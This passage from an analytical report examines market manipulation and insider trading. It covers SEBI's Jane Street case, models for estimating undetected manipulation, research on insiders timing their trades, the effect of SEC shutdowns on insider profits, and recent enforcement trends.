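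The dispute has so far been about documents, with Jane Street seeking order records that include who was on the other side of its trades. In early October 2026, the Securities Appellate Tribunal asked SEBI to specify what it had handed over beyond its legal duty, according to Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026). SEBI says it has supplied everything it relied on and that the identities are irrelevant because it does not allege collusion, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). The tribunal finished hearing arguments on 21 October and reserved its decision, which will settle what Jane Street can see, not whether it manipulated the market. The firm has deposited the ₹48.4 billion (about $503 million) that SEBI calls unlawful gains. The deposit lifted its trading ban, but as of early October it had not resumed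 trading in India.

If SEBI is right, the case is mainly one of opportunity, because the alleged offences took place when the most money depended on the index. They also took place in a market that recorded every order, which shows that a full record achieves little if nobody recognises what is in it. SEBI started looking in April 2024 because of press reports about a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its Indian trading strategies without permission.

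SEBI also alleges something close to displacement. In February 2025, the exchange, on SEBI's instructions, warned Jane Street against combining large options positions with trading that might influence the index. On 15 May, by SEBI's account, the firm bought ₹49 billion of share futures and ₹25 billion of index futures in the last two hours, but no shares. SEBI considers this an attempt to look compliant while manipulating the index through futures. The firm may instead have believed it was complying, although the warning letter mentioned derivatives as well as shares. SEBI reports the same pattern on two other days that month, but three days of trading, all on a different index, are not enough to show which explanation is right.

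### Making the final price less valuable to push

Besides watching the close more carefully, regulators can change how exchanges calculate the price. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš suggest replacing the closing price in contracts with an average price over a longer period, weighted by the number of shares traded at each price. This reduces G, the manipulator's gain, even when no one is watching.

The manipulator from the earlier model can be used to estimate how much this helps. That manipulator held a contract on H shares and made a best profit of λH²/4, where λ is the price impact of one share. Now suppose that the contract pays out on the average of n one-minute prices, and that each purchase moves the price only for the minute in which it happens. Buying x shares every minute raises the average by λx, which is worth λxH, but the manipulator overpays by λx² in each of the n minutes. The best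 purchase is x = H/2n, and

profit = λH²/4n

A 30-minute average therefore cuts the profit to one-thirtieth. The figures below use the quiet market from the earlier example, where buying 1,000 shares raises the price by $1.

| Price used by the contract | Size of contract | Best purchase | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last trade | 4,000 shares | 2,000 shares at once | $4,000 |
| 30-minute average | 4,000 shares | 67 shares a minute | $133 |
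| 30-minute average | 22,000 shares | 367 shares a minute | $4,033 |

Profit grows with the square of the contract's size, so a contract about five and a half times as large cancels the whole benefit of averaging. In India, Bank Nifty options already paid out on a 30-minute average on every day covered by SEBI's order. On 17 January 2024, Jane Street's bet in the expiring options peaked at ₹466 billion, while trading in the bank shares that whole day came to ₹292 billion. With positions that large, averaging over half an hour may not be enough. Limits on the size of options positions would address the problem more directly.

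The model also overstates the benefit of averaging because it assumes that the effect of each purchase fades within a minute. If the effect lasted for the whole half hour, a single purchase at the start would raise all 30 prices, and the profit on the smaller contract would return to $4,000. Real price impact lies between these two cases.

The choice of prices to average also matters. An average of daily closing prices depends on only one moment each day, and each of those prices is as easy to manipulate as any other close. In 1999, an American energy company agreed to a takeover whose price depended on the average of ten daily closing prices. Baron Capital, an investment firm whose clients had a large stake in the buyer, manipulated the closing prices, making the final trade on seven of the ten days.

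In a closing auction, the exchange collects buy and sell orders for several minutes and then carries them out together at the single price that allows the most shares to change hands, instead of using the last trade to set the closing price. Combining so many orders reduces the price impact of any one of them. If the exchange publishes the likely price as orders arrive, other traders also have time to respond. In the laboratory market, ordinary traders tried to profit from manipulators by offering more shares for sale in the last ten seconds, but not enough to keep the price accurate.

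SEBI's 2026 rule changes include a closing auction for Indian shares. An auction produces only one price, so using it to settle options would give up the protection of an average. In the simple model above, an auction is as safe as a 30-minute average only if an order moves the auction price at most a thirtieth as far as it would move the price in ordinary trading. A busy auction in a large bank's shares might come close to meeting that condition on a normal day. Meeting it would be harder on an expiry day, when a trader whose options position exceeds a whole day's trading in the shares has reason to send large orders.

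## Estimating manipulation that was never caught

Economists estimate uncaught offences by modelling offending and detection together, a method called detection-controlled estimation. Jonathan Feinstein developed it around 1990 and applied it to tax evasion and to safety violations at nuclear power plants. In a 2014 study, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš applied it to closing-price manipulation on American and Canadian stock exchanges.

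### An example with 100 people

The paper explains the method with an invented population of 100 people, half with a high IQ and half with a low one. Each half contains ten manipulators. Regulators catch nine of the ten with low IQs but only one of the ten with high IQs, who hide their manipulation better.

| | High IQ | Low IQ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Manipulators | 10 | 10 | 20 |
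| Manipulators caught | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Estimate after correction | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Someone who counted only the people caught would put the share of manipulators at 10%, half the true figure. They would also conclude that people with low IQs are nine times as likely to manipulate, when IQ makes no difference.

The correction needs a second characteristic that affects offending but not detection, which in the example is willingness to take risks. The low-IQ and high-IQ halves each contain ten risk-takers, and they are the manipulators. Regulators have caught nine of the ten in the low-IQ half, which suggests that about 90% of risk-takers manipulate. The high-IQ half should therefore contain about nine manipulators, eight of them uncaught. The estimate for the whole population rises to 18, close to the true 20.

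This method works only if IQ has no effect on who manipulates. Suppose only one of the high-IQ risk-takers was a manipulator, and regulators caught that one. The visible facts would be the same, and the method would still give an estimate of nine.

### Three equations

In the real study, the unit is a stock-day, meaning the closing price of one share on one day. The main model has three probabilities:

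- M is the chance that someone manipulated the price.
- D is the chance of direct detection, in which surveillance software picks up the manipulation.
- I is the chance of indirect detection, in which regulators find manipulation that the software missed, perhaps through a complaint or while investigating the same trader for something else.

Detection here includes prosecution. If regulators recognise manipulation but only send a warning, the study counts it as undetected.

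Each probability comes from a score, which is a weighted sum of the characteristics of the share, the day and the regulator:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of −4.5 gives about 1.1%. The chance that a stock-day leads to a prosecution is then

P(prosecuted) = M × [D + (1 − D) × I]

The researchers look for the weights that make the actual pattern of prosecutions most probable. With those weights, they can work out the chance that someone manipulated a price even though no prosecution followed:

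P(manipulated, given no prosecution) = M(1 − D)(1 − I) / [1 − M + M(1 − D)(1 − I)]

If M is 2%, D is 4% and I is 5%, the chance of a prosecution is 0.18%, and a closing price that led to no prosecution has a 1.8% chance of being manipulated. Adding up these chances over all closing prices that led to no prosecution gives the expected number of uncaught manipulations.

As in the example, the model needs some variables that affect only offending or only detection. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš choose them by what is known when someone decides whether to manipulate a price. D depends partly on how far the price moved in the last 30 minutes, how far buying outweighed selling, and how much of the price movement had reversed by 11 o'clock the next morning. I depends on the same measures over the surrounding two weeks. Nobody knows these figures at the time of the decision, so the study leaves them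 out of M. M depends on facts known beforehand, such as the share's liquidity, the number of analysts who follow it and whether the month is ending. The government regulator's budget and the exchange appear in all three equations.

A sharp price rise that vanishes overnight makes detection more likely, but it is also a sign that manipulation took place. If M leaves out such signs, the model may attribute the lack of prosecutions on calm days to poor detection when in fact nobody manipulated the price. The study partly tested for this problem by adding the end-of-day price movement to M, and the results were similar.

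### One closing price in ninety

The researchers searched for every case of closing price manipulation that American and Canadian regulators prosecuted between 1997 and the start of 2009. Eight cases had enough detail to use, and they covered 184 instances of manipulation in 31 stocks on four exchanges between 1998 and 2005. For comparison, the researchers used the other stock-days on the same exchange in the month up to each instance, about 1.25 million in total.

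Uncaught manipulation affected an estimated 1.08% of all closing prices in one version of the model and 1.14% in another. Regulators prosecuted manipulation of only about 0.004% of closing prices. For every prosecuted instance, an estimated 308 to 326 went undetected or unprosecuted. Some of these may have been obvious to regulators but hard to prove, because a case usually requires evidence of intent, such as a recorded telephone call. A recording from the Baron Capital case, quoted in Putniņš's doctoral thesis, *Closing price manipulation and the integrity of stock exchanges* (2009), includes the instruction to "drive the price up a little bit".

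Manipulation was more common at the ends of months and quarters. Of the prosecuted instances, 31% fell on the last trading day of a month, compared with 5% of the other stock-days. The pattern remains after adjusting for detection. For a share that no mutual fund owned, the odds of manipulation were about 2.8 times as high on an ordinary month-end as on other days, and about eight times as high at the end of a quarter. The increase was larger for shares that funds owned heavily, which suggests that fund managers caused much of it. This looks like the same opportunity effect as in the American share funds that inflated their portfolios at quarter-ends.

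The researchers divided shares into five groups by liquidity and found that manipulation was most likely in the third and fourth groups, counting from the most liquid. The least liquid shares have the cheapest prices to move, but less money depends on those prices, because funds hold little of these shares and few of them have options traded on them. In the earlier formula for a manipulator's profit, λH²/4, a small contract size H can lower the profit more than a large price impact λ raises it.

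The study also reports that a 1% larger regulatory budget goes with 2.0% less manipulation and a 1.5% higher rate of prosecution. These are the effects of an extra $1,000 of budget per listed stock, which is a 1% increase only for a regulator that has $100,000 per stock. At the average budget in the comparison sample, about $130,000, a 1% increase would go with 2.6% less manipulation and 2.0% more prosecution. At $10,000, close to the median for the prosecuted instances, it would go with only 0.2% less manipulation and 0.15% more prosecution. The estimates relate manipulation and prosecution to the level of the budget, and budgets rose steadily over the period, so they may include the effects of other gradual changes in the markets.

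### Low detection where manipulation is likely

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš conclude that manipulation tends to occur when the probability of detection is exceptionally low. The most direct evidence on timing comes from ranking stock-days by their estimated probability of manipulation. In the top 1%, the average probability of direct detection was 0.06%, compared with 4.5% on all other days. For indirect detection, the figures were 0.00002% and 5.6%.

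This follows from the estimate of 300 uncaught instances for each prosecuted one, so it is not separate evidence. On the other 99% of days, direct and indirect detection together would catch about 10% of manipulation. If manipulated prices had faced that risk, manipulation of 1.1% of closing prices would have led to prosecutions on about 0.11% of stock-days, nearly 30 times the actual figure. A model that estimates so much manipulation from so few prosecutions must also estimate that most of it happened where detection was unlikely.

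The final version of the main model also includes very little information about oversight. It estimates the probability of detection from the exchange, the regulator's budget for the year, and how the trading looked. It doesn't include how many analysts were on duty or how many alerts were waiting. Within one exchange and budget year, the estimates therefore vary only with the trading. A manipulator who bought gently would have a low estimated probability of detection whether or not oversight was thin at the time. In the laboratory, manipulators did trade more gently once they faced a penalty.

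Gentle trading may not explain most of the gap, however. The study found no significant difference between end-of-day trading in the top 1% and on other days. Unless a few extreme days raise the average elsewhere, the gap must then come mainly from differences between exchanges and budget years. (It is also possible that many of the top 1% were not manipulated at all. In the prosecuted instances, Putniņš found that manipulation raised the price by 1.4% to 1.9% at the end of the day.)

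The thesis contains an earlier version of the same model, with separate estimates for each exchange:

| Exchange | Legal cases | Share of prosecuted instances | Closing prices manipulated (estimate) | Uncaught instances per prosecuted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange | 2 | 18% | 2.06% | 635 |
| American Stock Exchange | 1 | 17% | 0.055% | 11 |
| Toronto Stock Exchange | 3 | 46% | 0.072% | 17 |
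| TSX Venture Exchange (Canada) | 2 | 20% | 0.036% | 6 |

The New York Stock Exchange accounts for 56% of the comparison stock-days but, on these estimates, about 98% of all manipulation. If the 2014 version has a similar pattern, the top 1% consists largely of New York stock-days, while the other 99% includes three exchanges with much higher estimated detection. The gap would then mostly reflect differences between exchanges. It could also reflect budgets, since the model estimates both more manipulation and less detection in years with less money. Neither explanation would mean that manipulators waited for times when fewer people were watching.

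The New York estimate comes from only two cases. In one, Baron Capital manipulated a single stock during a takeover. In the other, Schultz Investment Advisors pushed up the prices of four thinly traded investment funds at quarter-ends to raise its fees. Two such different schemes are a weak basis for estimating what hundreds of uncaught manipulators did.

### How much depends on the model

The thesis and the 2014 article use the same 184 instances and the same comparison days, but somewhat different variables. The overall estimate hardly changed, at 1.06% to 1.17% in the thesis and 1.08% to 1.14% in the article. The reported effects of a 1% larger budget changed more. The thesis reports 3.3% less manipulation and 2.9% more prosecution, while the article reports 2.0% less manipulation and 1.5% more prosecution.

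The article and the thesis differ on whether regulators already watch the riskiest days. Regulators also know that quarter-ends are risky and may look harder then, so both versions include a model in which the probability of manipulation can affect the probability of detection. In the article, direct detection becomes slightly more likely as manipulation becomes more likely, other things being equal, but in the thesis it becomes less likely. Putniņš suggested in the thesis that manipulators might be more strategic than regulators, or that manipulation is harder to prove at month-ends because many people have legitimate reasons to trade at the close. The reversal suggests that eight cases are too few to settle the question.

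The main model also assumes that the unmeasured influences on manipulation are unrelated to the unmeasured influences on detection. This assumption fails if a trader hears that the surveillance desk is short of staff and manipulates a price that afternoon. The shortage makes manipulation more likely and detection less likely, but the model has no variable for it. The model therefore assumes that traders don't time manipulation to unmeasured lapses in oversight, although that timing would matter most for this report.

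The 184 instances are also not independent, which could make the results look too certain. RT Capital's managers, for example, used the same method for the same reason dozens of times. To check for this problem, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš repeatedly resampled whole legal cases, and most variables remained statistically significant. They also removed each case in turn, estimated the model from the other seven, and tested it on the one removed. The model scored 0.90 at distinguishing prosecuted stock-days from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

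That test supports the model's predictions of prosecution, but it cannot show whether the model's separate estimates of how often manipulation occurs and how often it is detected are right. Prosecutions would occur on about 0.0035% of stock-days if 1.1% of closing prices were manipulated and regulators prosecuted 0.3% of the instances, or if 0.035% were manipulated and regulators prosecuted 10%.

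Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, make this criticism of a closely related model of corporate fraud. They tested that model on 2,000 invented companies, for which they knew the true probability of cheating. When the data followed the model's own formula, its estimates were accurate. When they replaced the straight-line relationships with curved ones, the estimates were badly wrong. Their alternative is to state an assumption about detection openly and then vary it. With an average detection rate of 30%, for instance, they estimate that no more than 15% of companies engage in accounting misconduct. (The closing price study did try four other distributions for its unmeasured influences, with very similar results, but that is a different test from bending the relationships themselves.)

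### Later estimates for insider trading

Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, applied the method to a much larger set of prosecutions, 453 American cases from 1996 to 2016. Of these, 365 involved mergers and 88 involved earnings announcements. They estimate that insider trading took place before about one in five mergers and one in twenty earnings announcements, and that regulators detected and prosecuted about 14% of it.

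This is more than 40 times the detection rate for closing prices. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the first counts each merger once, however many people traded on the news, while the second counts every manipulated closing price, even when one person manipulated ten of them.

The estimates are steadier with more cases. When Patel and Putniņš relaxed their assumptions about individual variables one at a time, the estimated share of mergers preceded by insider trading stayed near one in five. But their model implies prosecutions in 3% to 4% of mergers, while the actual figure was 5.4%. If insider trading took place before a fifth of mergers, a 5.4% prosecution rate would mean a detection rate of about 28%, twice the estimate. They also compared their yearly estimates with the number of informal inquiries that regulators opened. They call the correlation strong, but it was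 only about 0.3 over 21 years, which could easily be chance.

A more direct way to learn about uncaught offences is to study a case in which everyone was examined. Hahn and colleagues describe how Dyck, Morse and Zingales did this for corporate fraud. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors, who went over the clients' accounts again whether or not anyone suspected fraud. From what came to light, the three economists estimated that between 4.74% and 15% of companies were committing fraud. The estimate still depends on how much the new auditors found, but it doesn't require a model of which companies attract suspicion. Stock market regulators cannot easily repeat this, because trading records seldom reveal intent, but reviewers of AI agents can come close by examining a random sample of logged actions.

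## Insider trading in busy markets and during enforcement gaps

Insider trading prosecutions produce unusually detailed records. SEC documents often give the day someone received a tip, the days they traded and the day the news became public. Researchers can therefore compare the days an insider traded with the days they could have traded but didn't, which is rarely possible for other offences.

### Liquidity on the days insiders trade

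In *Chasing Private Information*, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2017) collected 5,058 trades in 615 companies from 453 cases that the SEC filed between 2001 and 2015. The median trade came two days after the insider learned the news and seven days before the public did. On the days insiders traded, their trades made up about 10% of trading in a company's shares and more than 30% of trading in its options, so they were often large enough to notice.

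Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that liquidity was higher on days when insiders traded. They compared those days with a period 21 to 35 trading days before the first insider trade in the same company, after subtracting the average for companies of similar size in the same industry. When insiders traded, the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which people can buy and sell, was narrower by about 7% of its average, and λ, the price impact of a trade in Kyle's model, was lower by about 9% of its average. Standard theory predicts low liquidity on such days, because market makers who suspect that an insider is present should protect themselves by widening the spread.

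This fits the prediction that insiders prefer busy markets, where other people's orders hide their own. But the insiders' own orders may also have made the market more liquid. A trader who posts an offer to buy at a fixed price and waits for a seller adds to the order book, which can narrow the spread. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta suspect that insiders in small companies often traded this way.

To try to isolate deliberate timing, the researchers looked at insiders who received their tip within three trading days of the announcement and so had little choice of when to trade. The pattern should be weak in this group if it came from insiders choosing their day, but it was just as visible. However, almost all of the pattern came from small companies, which is consistent with deliberate timing because choosing a good day saves an insider the most when trading their shares.

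Ahern (2018), in *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, reached a clearer answer with a different design. His sample covers 410 pieces of inside information, such as a coming takeover or a drug approval, at 312 companies. For each, he examined the period from 120 days to two days before the announcement and adjusted for the usual build-up in trading before an announcement. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta did not make this adjustment, so some of the extra liquidity they found may be ordinary anticipation of news.

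Ahern also measured how urgently an insider had to trade. One of his measures is 1 divided by the number of days left before the announcement, which gives 0.5 at two days and 0.01 at a hundred. When he ignored urgency, most measures of liquidity had no relationship with insider trading. When he included it, he found that insiders with long-lasting information avoided illiquid days, while urgent insider trading was more common on those days. A one-standard-deviation wider spread was associated, in urgent conditions, with an increase in the likelihood of insider trading equal to 26% of its average.

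The urgent trades probably show that when insiders cannot choose the day, their orders push the price and market makers respond. Insiders with more time can offset this by waiting for a day with plenty of other trading. The two studies still disagree about insiders with very little time, and Ahern's result for spreads weakens once he allows for how regulators find cases. His results for order flow, such as how far buying outweighs selling, are more reliable.

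If insiders do wait for busy days, they may be seeking a better price rather than hiding from regulators. Ahern cites earlier work by Collin-Dufresne and Fos on activist hedge funds, which buy shares in a company before publicly announcing their stake. This is generally legal, yet the funds also avoid illiquid days because they get a better price in a busy market. The same motive would be enough to explain why an illegal insider waits. That would make the choice of day an opportunity effect, although it also shows that people with valuable information will wait for better conditions when they can.

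Insiders' choice of what to trade is more clearly a response to regulators. Options offer a larger profit for a given outlay, but the SEC treats purchases of short-dated options that pay out only after a large price move as strong evidence of insider trading. Ahern suggests that sophisticated insiders avoid options for this reason. If so, they move the offence to a less conspicuous product rather than to a quieter time. Many other insiders still trade options, which make up almost a third of the trades in Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's sample.

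### The insiders nobody caught

Both studies include only insiders whom regulators caught. If surveillance software flags days with unusual trading, prosecuted trades will fall on those days even if the insiders who weren't caught choose their days at random.

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta compared cases from the SEC's whistleblower reward program, adopted in 2010, with the rest, because a case that starts with a colleague's tip doesn't depend on market conditions on the day of the trade. Market conditions did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers also looked separately at cases involving many companies, because investigators who catch a trader over one company usually examine that person's other trades, most of which would never have triggered an alert. The results were similar.

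Ahern estimated how likely it was that market data had led to each case, based on the network of people who had passed on the tip and whether agencies that do not watch the stock market, such as the FBI, were involved. Spreads and price impact were related to this likelihood, which suggests that insider trading is more likely to attract a regulator's attention in an illiquid market. A busy market would then lower the chance of detection as well as raise the gain.

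These checks concern how a case began, so they provide no evidence about insiders who avoided both the software and the informers. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that trades by people with more financial expertise left fainter traces in public data, so insiders who were never caught may well time their trades better than those who were prosecuted.

### Two changes in legal risk

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2024), in *Legal risk and insider trading*, extended their records to 530 SEC investigations, covering more than 6,500 trades in 975 companies, and built a model in which the chance of prosecution rises with the amount an insider trades. Without legal risk, the insider in the model trades more heavily as the announcement approaches. When the risk rises, the insider trades less in total and spreads the trades more evenly over the available time to avoid attracting attention on any single day,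 so a larger share of the trading happens early.

They tested this on two events. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Newman and Chiasson* that insider trading law was narrower than prosecutors had assumed. The ruling mainly helped people who had received information through social connections, so those who had obtained it directly served as a comparison group. The second event was Preet Bharara's tenure as US Attorney for the Southern District of New York, which covers Wall Street. Bharara was known for pursuing insider traders aggressively and successfully, which raised the risk for insiders in his district but not elsewhere.

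After the Newman ruling, the average dollar volume traded by people with second-hand tips rose by 30.8% of a standard deviation (about a third of the typical difference between traders, not a 30.8% rise in volume). Under Bharara, the normalised proportion of trading that came from insiders in his district fell by 66.9%. The value of the tips they acted on rose by 20.3% of a standard deviation compared with other districts, as expected if insiders passed up the less valuable ones.

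The evidence on timing is weaker. Insiders traded later after the Newman ruling and earlier under Bharara, as the model predicts, but Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found a statistically significant difference only for Newman. Neither result concerns a period of thin oversight, because oversight was equally close on every day between the tip and the announcement. Insiders who spread out their purchases made each one harder to notice.

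Data from prosecuted cases probably hide some of insiders' response to legal risk. Suppose ten insiders each buy 100 shares. When the legal risk rises, five cut back to 40 shares and the other five carry on as before, so the average across all ten falls to 70. But if surveillance detects only purchases above 50 shares, the five cautious insiders don't appear in the court records, and the average among prosecuted insiders stays at 100. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue on similar grounds that their estimates are a lower bound. They also found that insiders whose cases came from exchanges, brokers and market regulators responded to both events, although these insiders had probably traded the most conspicuously.

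The argument is less convincing for the value of tips. If investigators in New York prioritised cases with large profits during Bharara's tenure, the court records would contain more valuable tips even if insiders had not changed their behaviour.

Fines alone are too small to explain why insiders respond to legal risk. The median trader in these cases made a profit of $95,109, and the median financial penalty was $160,000. If traders who are caught lose their profit and pay the whole penalty on top of it, then G is 95,109 and F is 160,000 in the earlier formula, and insider trading is profitable on average unless the detection probability exceeds 37%. Patel and Putniņš estimate that the actual probability is about 14%. Prison and the end of a career presumably account for much of the deterrence, unless insiders greatly overestimate their chance of being caught.

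### A month without the SEC

A government shutdown changes the legal risk abruptly and briefly, which makes it much closer to a thin window than the Newman ruling or Bharara's tenure, which changed the risk for years. When Congress fails to approve funding, many US agencies have to send their staff home. During the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19, the SEC was closed from 27 December to 25 January and furloughed 94% of its staff. According to Bens, in *Do Corporate Insiders Behave When the SEC's Not Watching?*, the enforcement division worked at 8% of its normal capacity.

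The accounting researchers Daniel Bens, Gavin Cassar, Ying Huang and Thomas Keusch studied how company insiders, such as executives, traded shares in their own companies during that month. Insiders may trade legally if they don't use important confidential information, and in the United States they must report their trades publicly. The study therefore doesn't depend on anyone being caught, but it cannot identify which trades were illegal. It measures how profitable the trades were, because the researchers reasoned that people who use confidential information earn unusually high profits.

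The researchers made several comparisons, most of which Bens describes in *Do Corporate Insiders Respond to Variation in SEC Scrutiny?*:

- They compared profits during the shutdown with the same weeks in the two years before and the two years after, which allows for anything that happens every January.
- They compared insiders at US companies with insiders in other countries, whose regulators stayed open. This allows for events that affected markets worldwide.
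- They repeated the foreign comparison with Canadian companies alone, on the assumption that Canada's rules are similar to those in the United States.
- According to Bens's article *Do Corporate Insiders Behave When the SEC's Not Watching?*, they also looked at periods when a government shutdown had left the SEC working.

US insiders earned significantly more during the SEC's closure in both the comparison over time and the comparison with other countries. The average profit on a trade was 0.016% of the company's market value, against 0.011% in normal periods, according to Sanborn (2025), in *Government Shutdown Could Leave Markets Vulnerable to Insider Trading, UNH Expert Says*. For a company worth $14.6 billion, the sample average, the difference is about $730,000. Bens gave Sanborn a range of $800,000 to $1.6 million. Much of the gain came from "opportunistic" sales, which did not follow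 a routine or a preset schedule. Insiders were also more likely to sell ahead of very bad news.

Profits were about 45% higher, but misconduct may have risen by much more. The average includes honest trades, which may earn something too. Suppose that every dishonest trade earns the same amount in both periods and that every honest trade earns c. The concentration ratio for the shutdown is then

(0.016 − c) / (0.011 − c)

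| Profit on an honest trade (% of company value) | Concentration ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 1.8 |
| 0.010 | 6.0 |

The study does not determine which row is closest to the truth. The ratio would be lower if insiders broke the rules no more often but chose more valuable information to trade on.

### Why the rise took a week

*Economic Consequences of Political Polarization*, the published version of the study, estimates that abnormally profitable trading began after about a week.

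The SEC's capacity fell sharply on the first day of its closure. If insiders had known the true probability of detection and responded to it, their profits should have risen at once. The delay suggests that they responded to a belief that took time to change. The SEC had stayed open through the previous long shutdown, in 2013, by using money it had set aside, so insiders who remembered this would have expected it to stay open again until they absorbed the news of the closure.

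Insiders also had to guess how long the closure would last. According to a study that Kacperczyk and Pagnotta cite, SEC investigations begin about two years after the trade on average, so the agency can easily review three missed days later, but a missed month is harder to make up. FINRA is not a government agency and presumably kept producing alerts, but the SEC staff who would have followed them up were at home. By the second week, an insider could reasonably expect a backlog in which the SEC might never look at a suspicious sale.

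That expectation would have been correct. Bens and his colleagues found fewer enforcement actions over trades made during the shutdown than over trades made before it. The SEC sent no letters questioning companies' financial reports during the shutdown, and staff did not send extra ones afterwards to catch up. Nobody seems to have reviewed the records thoroughly since. Bens told Sanborn that the most practical remedy would be for the SEC to use analytical tools to search the missed period for unusual patterns once it reopens.

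Other research also suggests that insiders respond to how active the regulator appears. *Short memories?*, a study of how inside information leaks into share prices, found that an SEC enforcement action reduces leaks immediately, and that the effect is larger after a long period without enforcement. People who already expected close supervision would have less reason to change their behaviour.

The delay has other possible explanations. The first week of the closure included New Year, when few executives trade, so a rise in profits would have been harder to detect. Many companies also require executives to get approval before they trade, which can take days. Comparing the shutdown with the same weeks in other years keeps these factors from creating a false rise later on, but profits may still have risen in the first week by too little to detect. Learning is the most natural explanation for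 the delay, but one week in one shutdown is weak evidence for it.

### Could the shutdown itself explain the profits?

Besides closing the SEC, a shutdown delays payments to government contractors, holds up permits and leaves federal employees without pay. Executives would have known before investors how badly this was hurting their companies, and could have sold shares before the bad news came out. Their profits would then have risen because they had more confidential information to use (an opportunity effect), even if they thought the SEC was watching as closely as ever. The concentration of profits in sales ahead of very bad news fits this explanation as well as it fits the researchers' own.

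The foreign comparisons do not help here, because the shutdown did not affect foreign companies in the same way. Shutdowns that left the SEC open are a more useful comparison. The 2013 shutdown, for example, also disrupted contractors, so if disruption were the cause, insiders' profits should have risen then too. But that shutdown lasted only 16 days, so it may have done less damage. Comparing companies that depend on federal contracts with companies that do not would better distinguish between the explanations.

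The delay is also inconclusive. Damage from a shutdown builds up over time, so there would also have been little confidential bad news in the first week and more in the third.

The researchers analysed thousands of trades, including those from other years and countries, but the trades that could show an effect of the SEC's closure all took place during one shutdown in one country. Anything else unusual about American companies that January would affect many of these trades together. The large number of trades makes the estimate of that month's profits more precise, but it doesn't make it more certain that the SEC's closure caused them.

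If the closure caused the increase, most of it was probably additional insider trading rather than a change in timing. Insiders could not have saved up trades for a shutdown whose length they did not know, and those who did not expect the SEC to close had no reason to wait. They could still have brought forward sales they would otherwise have made in February. That would tend to lower profits after the SEC reopened, but Bens and his colleagues concluded that insiders behaved as though enforcement was weaker both during the shutdown and afterwards.

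### The 2025 shutdown

The government shut down again for 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November 2025. In a notice quoted in Squire Patton Boggs' *Corporate Insights*, the SEC said that it had very few staff available and could respond to emergencies. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, nevertheless said on 22 October that surveillance was continuing. According to PYMNTS's *SEC Chair Says Regulation Continues Despite Shutdown*, the agency had by then halted trading in eight foreign companies whose shares showed signs of manipulation, and Atkins said that the exchanges monitor their own markets first.

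Surveillance can continue during a shutdown even when investigations stop. The Block's *SEC crypto treasury probe frozen by shutdown* reported that the shutdown had most likely halted an inquiry into possible insider trading at companies that hold cryptocurrency. Halting trading in a manipulated share protects investors immediately and needs few people. An insider trading inquiry takes longer, and investigators often have to establish who told what to whom. The chance of detection may therefore have fallen much further for insider trading than for crude manipulation.

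No study of insiders' profits in this shutdown appears to have been published yet. One would be a good test of the learning explanation, under which profits should have risen with little or no delay this time, because insiders had seen the SEC close in 2018 and the agency announced its limited operations on the first day. If profits again took a week to rise, slow learning about whether the SEC was open would be a poor explanation, though uncertainty about how long the closure would last could still explain the delay.

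The aftermath of the shutdown may also have given insiders more to trade on. The SEC publishes its letters to companies some time after it sends them, and the backlog lengthened the wait. *Do Delayed Staff Comment Letter Releases Enhance Insider Trading Risks?* (2026) cites a warning from the newsletter writer Olga Usvyatsky that longer delays could create more opportunities for insider trading, since executives know about a critical letter before investors do. So far this is a concern without measurements to support it. If the warning is right, one lapse in oversight could increase both the gain from misconduct and the chance of escaping detection.

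### The fall in SEC cases

SEC enforcement has since fallen well below its usual level. The totals in WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) include follow-on actions, which bar people from the industry after an earlier conviction or court order and are not counted as standalone actions.

| Fiscal year (ends 30 September) | All enforcement actions | Standalone actions |
|---|---|---|
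| 2024 | 583 | 431 |
| 2025 | 456 | 303 |
| 2026 | 348 | 235 |

Total SEC enforcement actions fell by 40% in two years, and standalone actions fell by 45%. One likely cause is that the SEC's leadership has chosen to concentrate on fraud and harm to investors. Atkins said in the agency's results (SEC, 2026) that case numbers are not the most informative measure of success. Another likely cause is that the agency has lost many of the people who bring cases. Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller (2026), in *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions*, report that its total headcount fell by nearly 20% between the start of 2025 and October 2025. The government shutdown, which took six weeks out of fiscal 2026, likely contributed too, although Huffman, Jindra and Johannesson (2026), in *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture Of SEC Enforcement Trajectory*, found that activity remained low long after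 it ended.

None of this shows whether insiders broke the law more or less often, and the SEC may have decided to prosecute fewer of the offences it detected. The figures for insider trading vary especially widely. Hodgkins and colleagues counted 20 cases in the first half of fiscal 2025 but only six or seven in the first half of 2026. Huffman and colleagues estimated that insider trading made up about 22% of the 60 or so actions in the following quarter, or roughly 13 cases, compared with none in the same quarter a year earlier. Insiders' behaviour is unlikely to have changed that quickly, and the cases mostly concern trades from years before. In one action in May 2026, the SEC charged 21 people over a scheme that it said had lasted a decade.

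Counts of market manipulation cases vary by source. For the first half of fiscal 2026, Hodgkins and colleagues found two among 67 actions, while King & Spalding's *SEC Enforcement Under the Current Administration* found six among 60. With so few cases, classifying actions differently can triple the total.

The same caution applies to the number of insider trading cases the SEC brought in 2019, which was 32, the fewest in more than 20 years. Bens calls this consistent with his findings, but investigations start two years after the trade on average, so most of those cases must have concerned trades made before the shutdown. The low number may reflect the month of work that the SEC lost, and is weak evidence of what insiders did during that month.

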